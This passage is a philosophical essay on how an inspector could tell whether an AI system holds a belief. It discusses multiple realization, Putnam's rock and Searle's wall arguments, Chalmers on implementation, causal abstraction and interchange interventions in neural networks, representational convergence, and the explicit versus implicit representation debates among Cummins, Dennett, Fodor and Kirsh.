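An inspector who had seen only the bit program might search the log program for a stored bit, find none, and wrongly conclude that the log program had no information about the door. Failing to find a pattern shows that a system lacks a belief only if there is reason to think that the system couldn't have the belief without that pattern.

The fact that the log program works without a stored bit is no evidence that the bit in the bit program does nothing. David Lewis made this point about pain by comparing it to a lottery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent until we learn that there is one winning number per week. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

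Physicists already accept identifications like this. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, temperature is a somewhat different quantity. A vacuum can also have a temperature, even though it contains no molecules.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, stated the idea more exactly. For each type of structure $T$ that can be in a mental state $M$, there is a physical state $P$ such that, as a matter of law,

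$$T(x) \rightarrow \big(M(x) \leftrightarrow P(x)\big)$$

In words, a system of that type is in the mental state exactly when it is in the physical state. $P$ may differ for another type of structure. Kim supports the link between the two states by imagining engineers trying to build something with a particular psychology. For each mental state, they have to give it a physical state that occurs when and only when the mental state does, or they couldn't control whether the mental state occurs.

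This helps an inspector, because each system contains something to find, though it may be hard to find. Kim allows $P$ to be a list of alternatives, in case a system has several mechanisms for the same job. In the log program, $P$ is having one entry, or three, or five, and so on. Somebody who knows how the program works can shorten this to "an odd number", but the inspector of a trained network isn't given such a short description. The type $T$ may also be very narrow. At the extreme, it covers one individual at one time, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is hard to reconcile with the generality that people expect of a science. The inspector of a language model could then have to start again after every round of training.

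Functionalists who agree about all of this still disagree about what the belief is. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, Lewis holds that a mental state is whatever occupies a certain causal role, a view called realiser functionalism. On this view, if the bit program has a belief at all, the belief is the bit's being 1, and the log program's belief is the log's having an odd number of entries. These are different states that share a name, just as 03 and 61 have both been "the winning number".

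Role functionalists say that the belief is a second-order property, the property of having some state or other that plays the role. *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) calls this the "hard-core" version. On this view, the two programs have the same property. Realiser functionalists can more simply explain how a belief causes an answer, since the bit clearly causes it, but they have more trouble saying what two believers have in common.

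Someone inspecting a single system can look for the state that plays the role, whichever view she holds. When she finds it, Lewis would say she has found the belief, while a role functionalist would say she has found what makes the attribution true. The disagreement matters more when someone claims that a person and a language model believe the same thing.

### Whether it really happens

So far the argument has relied heavily on imaginary robots. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think the evidence for multiple realization in real minds is much weaker than most of their colleagues suppose. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they say that multiple realization requires things to do the same job in relevantly different ways, with the differences contributing to how they do it. Getting the same result from different materials is not enough. Two corkscrews with handles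 of different colours don't qualify, because the colour has nothing to do with removing corks.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro accept that eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects are a real case of one ability, seeing, implemented in different ways. But they reject one of the best-known examples from neuroscience, in which experimenters redirected the nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, apparently using a different kind of brain tissue, but they did significantly worse on visual tests. Polger and Shapiro conclude that this isn't quite the same ability as normal ferret sight.

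By their standard, moving the bit program to another make of computer probably doesn't create a different realisation, just as changing the colour of a corkscrew's handle doesn't. The bit program and the log program are better candidates for different realisations, because swapping a digit and counting a list are different ways of keeping track of a door.

Shapiro had earlier posed a dilemma for anyone who thinks such cases are important. If two mechanisms share the properties that matter to their job, they aren't really different realisations. If they don't, hardly any laws will be true of both, and those laws will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

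The door programs suggest a reply. Suppose the switch fails to send one pulse. From then on, all three programs will print "open" when the door is shut and "shut" when it is open. A technician can predict this without knowing which program is running, and can use the reversed output to trace the fault to the switch. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar point about people, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An American who has just seen a car accident picks up a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that he wants to call for help and that he knows the emergency number is 911 can predict that he will dial another 1. A description of his nerves and muscles would not reveal the pattern he shares with other callers.

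This reply shows that a shared description of different mechanisms can be useful, but it doesn't show how often different mechanisms share a mental state. Artificial systems don't easily settle that question. An engineer can quickly write a dozen door programs, but people have to agree that each program has a belief before they can count them as a dozen ways of having one.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale warn that people who find multiple realisation everywhere tend to describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. On such descriptions, an octopus and a person both count as "hungry" even if their states are only loosely similar, while small differences between their neurons count as differences in kind. The same mismatch can arise when comparing neural networks. Two networks trained separately will almost never have the same weights, so whether they have "the same"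 representation depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

### Whether separately trained networks converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on a single space that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This is supposed to happen even when the models have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. If a strong form of the hypothesis were true, learning to read one large model would teach an inspector a good deal about how to read others.

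*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives two reasons why different models might converge on similar representations. Training may favour simple representations, and the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. According to the paper, it is unclear how far this hypothesis holds, though most results suggest that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge in some way.

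Researchers can test this by running the same inputs through two networks and comparing how the inputs relate to one another in each. They can't compare activations number by number, because the fifth number in one network needn't have anything to do with the fifth in another. For each input, such as "the door is open", they might list the ten inputs with the closest activations in each network and count how many appear on both lists. Other measures compare the overall pattern of similarities, not just the nearest neighbours.

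Results depend on how convergence is measured. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) reports that convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, while agreement about nearest neighbours persists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that, in its vision-language comparisons, agreement about relations does extend to the overall structure and generally grows with model capacity. But convergence weakens as the distances have to match more exactly.

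*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the most sceptical results. It compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The models were alike mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and they were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure that is 1 when two networks have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, while trained models scored only 0.612. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and data, and is not evidence of a common model of reality.

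The score for untrained models is a useful warning, because those networks have learned nothing, so their similarity can't come from knowledge of the world. But the two scores don't fully support the conclusion. Training could remove one kind of similarity and add another, and a single score wouldn't distinguish that from a simple loss of similarity.

An inspector may want to take a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off a network's activations, and use it on a different network from the one it was trained on. The probe may not work there, even if the two networks have converged on exactly the same geometry. Suppose one network produces the activations (2, 1) when a door is open and (−2, 1) when it is shut, and the probe classifies the door as open if the first number is positive. Another network has the same geometry rotated by 90 degrees, so it produces (−1, 2) for open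 and (−1, −2) for shut. The two points are 4 apart in both networks, but in the second the first number is always −1, so the probe always classifies the door as shut.

She could fix this if she knew how the two networks were related. A probe of this kind multiplies the activations $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results, which gives $w \cdot x$. If the other network's activations are $y = Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation, then

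$$(Rw)\cdot y = w \cdot x$$

so rotating the probe in the same way makes it work again. She can estimate $R$ by running the same sentences through both networks. With real networks the fit will be imperfect. A rotation keeps all distances exactly the same, and exact distances are where *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* finds the least agreement.

Model stitching is a more demanding comparison. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as a rigorous test of whether two networks' representations are interchangeable. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connector, and check whether the combined network still does its task. If it does, the later layers can use the other network's early representations, although the connector may be partly responsible for the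 success.

The inspector cannot predict from these measures whether a particular probe will transfer, so she has to test it on the new network with sentences whose answers she already knows. If it fails, she should train a new probe on that network before concluding that the network has no information about the door.

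## One system, many computational descriptions

The log program from the previous section stores a growing list of times, but an inspector can also describe it as a single bit that flips at every pulse. Both descriptions are correct and give the same answer about whether the door is open. Some philosophers have argued that physical systems fit far more descriptions, including unrelated ones. If they are right, a belief that an inspector finds by using one description may only reflect her choice of that description.

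### A rock that runs every program

In 1988, about twenty years after proposing that mental states are states of a machine table, Putnam rejected the idea. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and an open system is anything affected by its surroundings, such as a rock. Chalmers sets out the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

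Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity reach it from outside. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and let $s_1$ stand for all the total states it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ for those of the second minute, and so on up to $s_7$. None of these groups overlap. Now take an automaton that simply alternates between two states, A and B, and define two physical states of the rock:

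$$a = s_1 \lor s_3 \lor s_5 \lor s_7 \qquad\qquad b = s_2 \lor s_4 \lor s_6$$

The rock is in state $a$ if it is in any of the odd-numbered groups, and in state $b$ if it is in any of the even-numbered ones. If $a$ counts as A and $b$ counts as B, the rock has run the automaton. The bit program would go through the same sequence if the door moved once a minute:

| Minute beginning | Group | State of the automaton | Bit program |
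|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $s_1$ | A | 0, "shut" |
| 12:01 | $s_2$ | B | 1, "open" |
| 12:02 | $s_3$ | A | 0, "shut" |
| 12:03 | $s_4$ | B | 1, "open" |
| 12:04 | $s_5$ | A | 0, "shut" |
| 12:05 | $s_6$ | B | 1, "open" |
| 12:06 | $s_7$ | A | 0, "shut" |

Nothing here depends on the choice of automaton. Grouping the seven states differently would give a run of some other machine.

Putnam accepted that a system, such as a rock, can't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs unless it has suitable inputs and outputs itself. But he argued that any system with the right outputs would then implement every automaton that could have produced them. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If Putnam is right, the first machine implements the second. An inspector who looked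 inside a system would then learn nothing about its computations that she couldn't learn from its behaviour, and functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, as Putnam concluded.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

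Searle thought this was a symptom of a deeper problem, that a physical state is a computational state only relative to somebody's interpretation. A carburettor is defined by its physical effects, which limit what it can be made from, but the standard definition of a computer requires only that someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states. Searle thought that a stricter definition could probably stop walls from counting as word processors, but that computational states would still depend on interpretation.

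### What the rock would have done

Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural groupings of physical states and arbitrary ones. If he is right, there is no objective basis for rejecting "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" as an improper physical state. The log program also records an open door as a long list of alternatives, "one entry, or three, or five".

He objects instead that the rock went through the sequence only once, under the conditions of those seven minutes. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go on to state $b$ whenever it is in state $a$, however it got there. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group. If the automaton's table has a rule that C leads to D, the rock must also have a state for C that would lead to a state for D, even if the run never reaches C.

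Besides excluding rocks, this requirement matters because people who attribute beliefs care about what the system would do if things were different. A robot that believes the door is open would normally behave differently if it saw the door close, but the record of a single trip on which the door stayed open doesn't show whether the robot would do so.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. Whether a trace is enough may depend on the mental state. Chalmers mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who doubts that blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could change what the system consciously experiences. But blocking an idle connection could easily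 change what a system believes, if the system would use that connection to answer a question about the door.

Chalmers then shows that his requirement is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. A scratch on the surface could serve as the dial. With the dial at 1, the clock states count alternately as A and B. With the dial at 2, they count as C, D and whatever follows D. The clock would have kept going in any conditions, so every transition in the table now holds, including those that never happened. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they never respond to anything.

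Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. The log program records its inputs, so each history of pulses leaves it in a different state. In any such system, one can label each state with the state another automaton would be in after the same inputs. Chalmers proves that a system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs. The machine that always prints 0 would implement the prime tester after all if it also kept a list of the numbers it had received.

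He solves this by describing a system's state as a list of parts, $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$, with a rule for how each part changes. He calls this a combinatorial-state automaton. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. If the first part's value came from one history and the other parts' values from another, the system would still have to move to the right next state.

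Adding an input memory to each part would not pass this test, because the first part's next state would depend only on its own record, but the automaton's rules make it depend on the other parts too. A fake could pass only if every part copied the contents of all the parts at each step. With three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, times its original length.

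If Chalmers is right, whether a system implements a given complex automaton is an objective question, and for rocks and walls the answer is almost certainly no. He admits that his account still counts the impossibly large fakes as implementations, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, though he doesn't say exactly what that means. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. This problem is more serious for someone inspecting a neural network, where one variable may be spread over many activations and each activation may contribute to several variables.

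### Two programs in one circuit

Chalmers's conditions can leave more than one description standing. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each can be at a low voltage (under 2.5 volts), a medium one (2.5 to 5) or a high one (over 5). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. An engineer who counts only high voltages as 1 will find that the gate computes AND. If she counts medium voltages as 1 too, she will find that it computes OR:

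| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both readings are short, and both would hold for every possible input. Shagrir builds gates like this one into larger circuits that each implement two complicated automata at once. If 1 on some wire means that the door is open and 0 means that it is shut, the same 3 volts records an open door on one reading and a shut door on the other.

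One option is to prioritize the most detailed description, on which the gate has three values and is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate. Shagrir thinks it would be ad hoc to tie minds to this description, because a person would then no longer count as having a mind if scientists discovered that some of her neurons had three stable states instead of two. Another option is to look at what the output wire is connected to. If it controls an arm that moves only at high voltages, the AND reading seems right. But the arm might move slowly at medium voltages and quickly at high ones, and then someone has to decide whether moving slowly counts as moving.

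Shagrir argues against the claim that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. An inspector doesn't need that claim, because she can use facts about the robot's surroundings, such as whether the door is open or shut when the wire is at a medium voltage, as long as she admits that she didn't get them from the circuit.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers who study neural networks face the same problem when they ask which algorithm a network has learned. A common approach, causal abstraction, matches the network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Like Chalmers's conditions, it covers what would happen in situations that didn't arise.

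In one task that researchers use, a system is given four items and must output "same" if the first pair and the last pair both match or neither does, and "different" if only one pair matches. For "cat, cat, dog, hen", only the first pair matches, so the correct output is "different". An obvious algorithm works out whether each pair matches, stores each result as a variable, and compares the two results.

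To test whether a network does this, a researcher also runs it on "cat, hen, dog, dog", where the first two items don't match. She copies the activations that she thinks carry the first answer from this run into the run on "cat, cat, dog, hen". If she is right about them, the network now has "no" for both answers and should output "same". This is an interchange intervention. After many such swaps, she calculates the interchange intervention accuracy:

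$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

The variable may not have units of its own, so researchers usually apply a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the activations. They swap some of the resulting numbers and then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to turn them back into activations. In most research, $\phi$ is linear, and often a rotation. Researchers train the map to make the network match the algorithm as closely as possible.

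Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, on five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with finite pieces of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
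- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match with the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Because every layer is assumed to have different activations for different inputs, its activations record the input, as Chalmers's input memory does. A powerful enough map can identify the input from the activations and label them with whatever value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. Because every output can be produced by some pattern of activations, the map can also turn swapped values back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires.

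According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), philosophers had presumed that stricter conditions on implementation, such as causal or counterfactual ones, would get around arguments like Putnam's and Searle's. The theorem shows that the conditions in causal abstraction don't do so unless the map is also limited.

The theorem doesn't establish that such a map can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. On the matching task, their most complex map achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent on small networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the third layer of a trained network than in the earlier ones. This difference, which could have been taken as evidence of where the network stored the variables, disappeared with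 non-linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues got even better scores with language models. The models had to continue a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". They tested an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. They found near-perfect matches in untrained models of every size, and also matched the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned the task. An untrained model has no method for working out who got the mango, so the good match must be due in large part to training the map.

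Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One that stored the first item as its variable scored only about 50 per cent on the matching task with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that this was because the maps were too small. The maps for the mango task also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data.

### Counting the rivals

Limiting the map still doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to go through the possible explanations one by one. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. (The bit program uses the same function, since the door is now open if exactly one of "it was open before" and "a pulse has just arrived" is true.) A network could compute XOR in several ways, such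 as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking for each of the two combinations in which only one input is true.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the whole task on their own, and found 85 that did it perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, not counting mappings already covered by a larger one.

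As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When a network of fixed size had to compute several functions at once, the number of interpretations fell, with little further drop after four functions. This offers some hope for language models, which perform many tasks. But language models are also vastly larger than these networks, and a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few small layers alone.

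Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without choosing between explanations of what that algorithm is. They make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't matter to the task, then check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if the variant is always the closer match.

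They tested this on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list, while others count or look for duplicates. The four sorting methods had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the other methods. On sentences like the one about the mango, GPT-2 language models scored 0.73 with one another and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score between the two families was 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

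If this works more generally, an inspector who has understood a small model could apply what she learned to a larger one. But she still wouldn't know whether she had understood the small one correctly. Sun and Toneva also need to know which parts of a network don't matter before they can make the variants. For the language models, they used circuits that other researchers had found, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that other circuits might have worked as well.

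### Reasons for preferring one description

An inspector could avoid many unwanted matches by allowing only simple maps, but she needs a reason for this restriction beyond wanting to exclude those matches. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, suggests one. By Putnam's method, even the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on implement any program, since one can pair each number with a step of the program. But the pairing only lists the steps, so anyone who writes it down must already know what the program does. By contrast, before the door has moved, an inspector can state the rule that an odd number of log entries means "open" and then use it to predict what the log program will print.

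One reason to prefer linear maps in particular is that units work on weighted sums of their inputs, so a unit in the next layer can respond directly to a property that a weighted sum recovers. If recovering the property takes a ten-layer map, the rest of the network may be unable to use it. But several layers together can compute things that a single weighted sum can't, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which an inspector using only linear maps will miss. Allowing any map that the remaining layers could compute would be better, but that limit is much harder to apply.

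In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on the mango task, linear maps gave a good match only as the model learned the task, while their most complex map gave one from the start. They were inclined to take this as support for linear maps but said they couldn't justify that formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task. An inspector can at least repeat her search on an untrained copy of the network and distrust any map that scores as well on that copy.

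Simplicity is a less convincing way to choose between explanations that are all fairly simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a quite different explanation just because it needs one more unit. In their experiments, no explanation stood out as the simplest.

The case for testing a map on new inputs is stronger, because it is the same as the case for Chalmers's requirement. Someone who says that certain activations record who got the mango is making a claim about sentences she hasn't tried, including ones with other names. A map that fails on new names doesn't support that claim. But testing on new inputs can't always settle which of several rival explanations is right. The XOR network has only four possible combinations of inputs, and all the explanations of it handle all four. Both readings of Shagrir's gate also cover every input it could receive.

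In those cases, the inspector might ask what the system is for. An engineer who designed Shagrir's gate as an AND gate has a good reason to count only high voltages as 1. Boccardi (2008) argues in *Computational Externalism* that rival descriptions will keep multiplying unless the labels go only to states that already have a meaning, which he thinks they get from their function. Shagrir worries that such proposals are circular in a theory meant to explain meaning in terms of computation. An inspector's reasoning would also be circular, to a lesser degree, if she chose a description because it made a state mean "the door is open" and then cited the description as evidence that the state had that meaning.

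No designer decided what each unit in a neural network should do, but the network's training history helps explain why its weights are as they are, so using that history to choose between interpretations isn't arbitrary. However, training usually rewards only the final output. The XOR network's training gives no reason to prefer any one of the 45,543 circuit interpretations, because they all produce the rewarded output. A network may also have learned something other than what its trainers intended, and an inspector who assumed it had learned what they intended would not discover this.

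When several descriptions pass all these tests, the inspector can still use McCarthy's rule that a machine has only the beliefs included in every good account of it. In every explanation of the XOR network, the output shows whether exactly one input is true. The steps in between differ from one explanation to another, so she has no grounds for saying that the network first judges that at least one input is true.

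## Looking for an explicit representation

After settling on a description of a system, an inspector can search it for a representation with the content of the supposed belief. Dennett described a case in which she wouldn't find one. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

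Chandler (2000) reports in *On Being Inexplicit* that Dennett counts something as an explicit representation if it is a physical item in the right place in the system, it has an interpretation, and the system has a mechanism for reading it. Dennett thought the designer's remark was a fair description even without such an item, because taking the intentional stance means attributing whatever beliefs best predict the behaviour. Other philosophers think the remark is false or explains nothing.

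### Why the queen comes out early

In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Cummins (1986) asked what might be going on inside such a program, which he called CHESS. He first pointed out that an inspector should look at the representations that exist while the program runs, not just at its code. Suppose CHESS has a rule that, in certain circumstances, makes it form the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, that piece will be the queen, so CHESS will form the goal of deploying the queen even though the rule doesn't mention queens. Cummins found this case boring because the goal is still explicit, and went on to cases in which CHESS never forms such a goal.

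He used the term "inexplicit information" for information that a system has without any item that carries it. His example is a system for finding faults in circuits, which checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. If it is now checking the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is OK, since it couldn't have reached this instruction otherwise. It needn't store "the power supply is OK" anywhere. Cummins called this information control-implicit, because it depends on which instruction the system has reached. An inspector can confirm it by checking that every route to the capacitor check goes through the power-supply test. (Cummins allows that such information may be false. The power supply could have failed since the test.)

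CHESS might bring out its queen for a similar reason. Suppose it considers moves with its lowest-rated pieces first, and tries a higher-rated piece only if it finds no acceptable move. The programmer expected this to keep the queen from coming out early. But suppose CHESS also prefers aggressive moves, which makes sense later in a game. Early on, the lower-rated pieces have few aggressive moves, so CHESS rejects their moves and gets to the queen much too soon. It has in effect decided that only a queen move will do, without having any goal of getting the queen out early.

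Other information lies partly in a system's surroundings, and Cummins called it domain-implicit. His example is a set of directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." These directions carry information about where he lives, since they would be wrong if they led to the bus depot. But nobody could work out his address from the directions and the starting address alone. Someone with directions to his house and to his friend Paul's would have to follow both sets, on the streets or on a detailed map, to tell whether the two men live in the same place.

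Similarly, CHESS might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit these tactics until CHESS can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. Cummins considers it misleading to say that CHESS thinks it should get its queen out early, since if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent.

An inspector could distinguish these two explanations by changing the opponent. If the tactics are the cause, CHESS should keep its queen at home against players who are too weak to exploit them. If the cause is the order in which it considers moves, it should bring the queen out against almost anyone.

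### Executing a rule without believing it

Cummins's last example is a program that contains this rule:

IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN.

Here a line of the listing practically states the supposed belief that the queen should come out early, but Cummins denies that CHESS has this belief. The programmer believed it, but CHESS only executes the rule, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. The line may also be on the computer's disk, but a separate program, the interpreter, reads it there and carries out CHESS's instructions. If engineers built CHESS as a special-purpose circuit, it would play the same way without the line being anywhere in the machine.

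By contrast, CHESS does represent the positions of the pieces. Another instruction makes it update a record of the position whenever the opponent has moved, and it consults this record when choosing its own moves. Cummins thinks that a belief requires at least three things:

- A representation of the world exists in the system at run time.
- The system can use it as a premise in reasoning.
- The representation is open to evidence, so that the system could revise it.

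He calls these necessary conditions, so a representation might meet all of them and still not be a belief.

The difference between a premise and an instruction affects what a system can do. In another of Cummins's examples, a novice at repairing appliances believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in. When one doesn't start, she infers that she should check the plug. An expert skips the inference and just checks the plug. A program could work either way. A program that executes the expert's rule would be faster, but one that stores the novice's belief could also infer that unplugging a toaster will keep it from starting during a repair.

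Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson as saying that a machine can use a stored statement for purposes its designer didn't foresee, and that a stored statement is easier to change than knowledge built into a program. Others, including Stanley Rosenschein, think that designers can achieve a lot without stored statements by doing the reasoning themselves in advance and building in the results.

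Cummins accepts that knowledge stops being knowledge when it turns into instructions that a system merely executes. This can be true even though human experts know that appliances need electricity. An expert can usually explain why she checks the plug, which a program with only the instruction could not do, so she probably still has the belief as well as the habit.

### Fodor's demand and Dennett's answer

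In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor summed up his representationalism in the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", which Chandler quotes. It means that a belief can cause an action only if an explicit representation with that content helps to cause it. The planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but no state that represents those laws causes their motion, so for Fodor they don't believe the laws.

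Fodor allowed that people also attribute beliefs more loosely, as when they say someone believes a thing that she would work out if asked. He compared this to calling impure liquids "water", although it is the H₂O in them that quenches thirst. He accepted such attributions but denied that they explain anything the person does.

One of Dennett's examples might seem to count against this. Four men have different information, but in each case it implies that there has been a murder in Trafalgar Square. Anyone can predict that all four will say yes if asked whether there has been one. Chandler replies that each man can work out the conclusion when asked, and then represents it. The chess program is a better example for Dennett, because it never draws any conclusion about getting its queen out early.

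Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, agrees that people can't do without talk of beliefs and desires in practice, but he doesn't see how this shows that beliefs are internal causes. He asks what Fodor would say if scientists found internal states that had contents and caused behaviour but weren't much like beliefs. He also compares beliefs to genes. Biologists learned a great deal by treating each gene as a separate expression written in DNA. If the molecular details turn out not to fit, they can conclude that strictly speaking there are no such genes, which they would never have found out without first making the assumption. Dennett thinks psychologists can likewise look for Fodor's inner sentences, and retreat to a more modest view if they need to.

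This dispute depends partly on what else the attribution predicts. A player who believes she should get her queen out early will probably move pawns out of its way, and she may change her mind after losing several games. If CHESS only executes the rule about deploying the queen, it may do neither. The designer's remark would then predict one habit correctly and get much else wrong. That seems a good reason to side with Cummins about CHESS. But a program that did all these things without explicitly representing anything about early queen moves would be much better evidence for Dennett.

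Chandler suggests that CHESS has a tacit desire to get its queen out, not a belief. He thinks a system can want something because its behaviour has the function of bringing that thing about, even if nothing inside represents it. His example is a fungus that strangles roundworms with a small loop and so, in his view, wants to kill them. But in most of Cummins's versions, nobody designed CHESS to bring out its queen, and it does so only because of a mistake. Chandler's account fits the version with the rule much better.

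### What makes information explicit

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh asked in 1990 how to state precisely the difference between explicit and implicit information. The expression $\sqrt[3]{125}$ determines the number 5, but a system has to do some work to get 5 from it. Kirsh describes computation as the process of making implicit information explicit.

According to Chandler, Kirsh objects that definitions like Dennett's cover how a system stores an item but not how much work it takes to use it. For Kirsh, information is explicit only if the system can retrieve it in constant time, meaning a time that doesn't grow with the size of the data. The bit program that keeps track of a door reads a single digit, so the door's state is explicit in it. The log program has to count its entries, which takes far longer with a million entries than with three. The door's state is therefore only implicit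 in the log, although the log contains all the information needed to work it out. The programmer could make the state explicit by having the program keep a running total of the entries in binary, because the last digit of a binary number is 1 exactly when the number is odd.

By this standard, it doesn't matter whether a human can read an item. A programmer may write the comment "the door is open" beside a line of the robot's code, but the computer ignores comments, so the robot can't use it. A 1 at some memory address means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the program, yet the robot may be able to use it immediately. Kirsh also warns that a structure in a machine's memory may have the same name as one of the designer's concepts even though the machine doesn't grasp that concept. For the machine to grasp it, the structure has to play the right part in reasoning, perception and action.

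Under Kirsh's limit, sentences in Fodor's language of thought might not count as explicit, because longer sentences take longer to parse. Chandler thinks this doesn't matter, since the information becomes explicit once the system has extracted and used it.

The limit also counts too much information as explicit in many neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same number of steps for every input of a given size, so anything it can compute from its activations would count as explicit in them. It seems better to ask how many layers the network needs to extract the information from an activation pattern. The more layers it needs, the less explicit the information is. Explicitness then comes in degrees, as *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also proposes.

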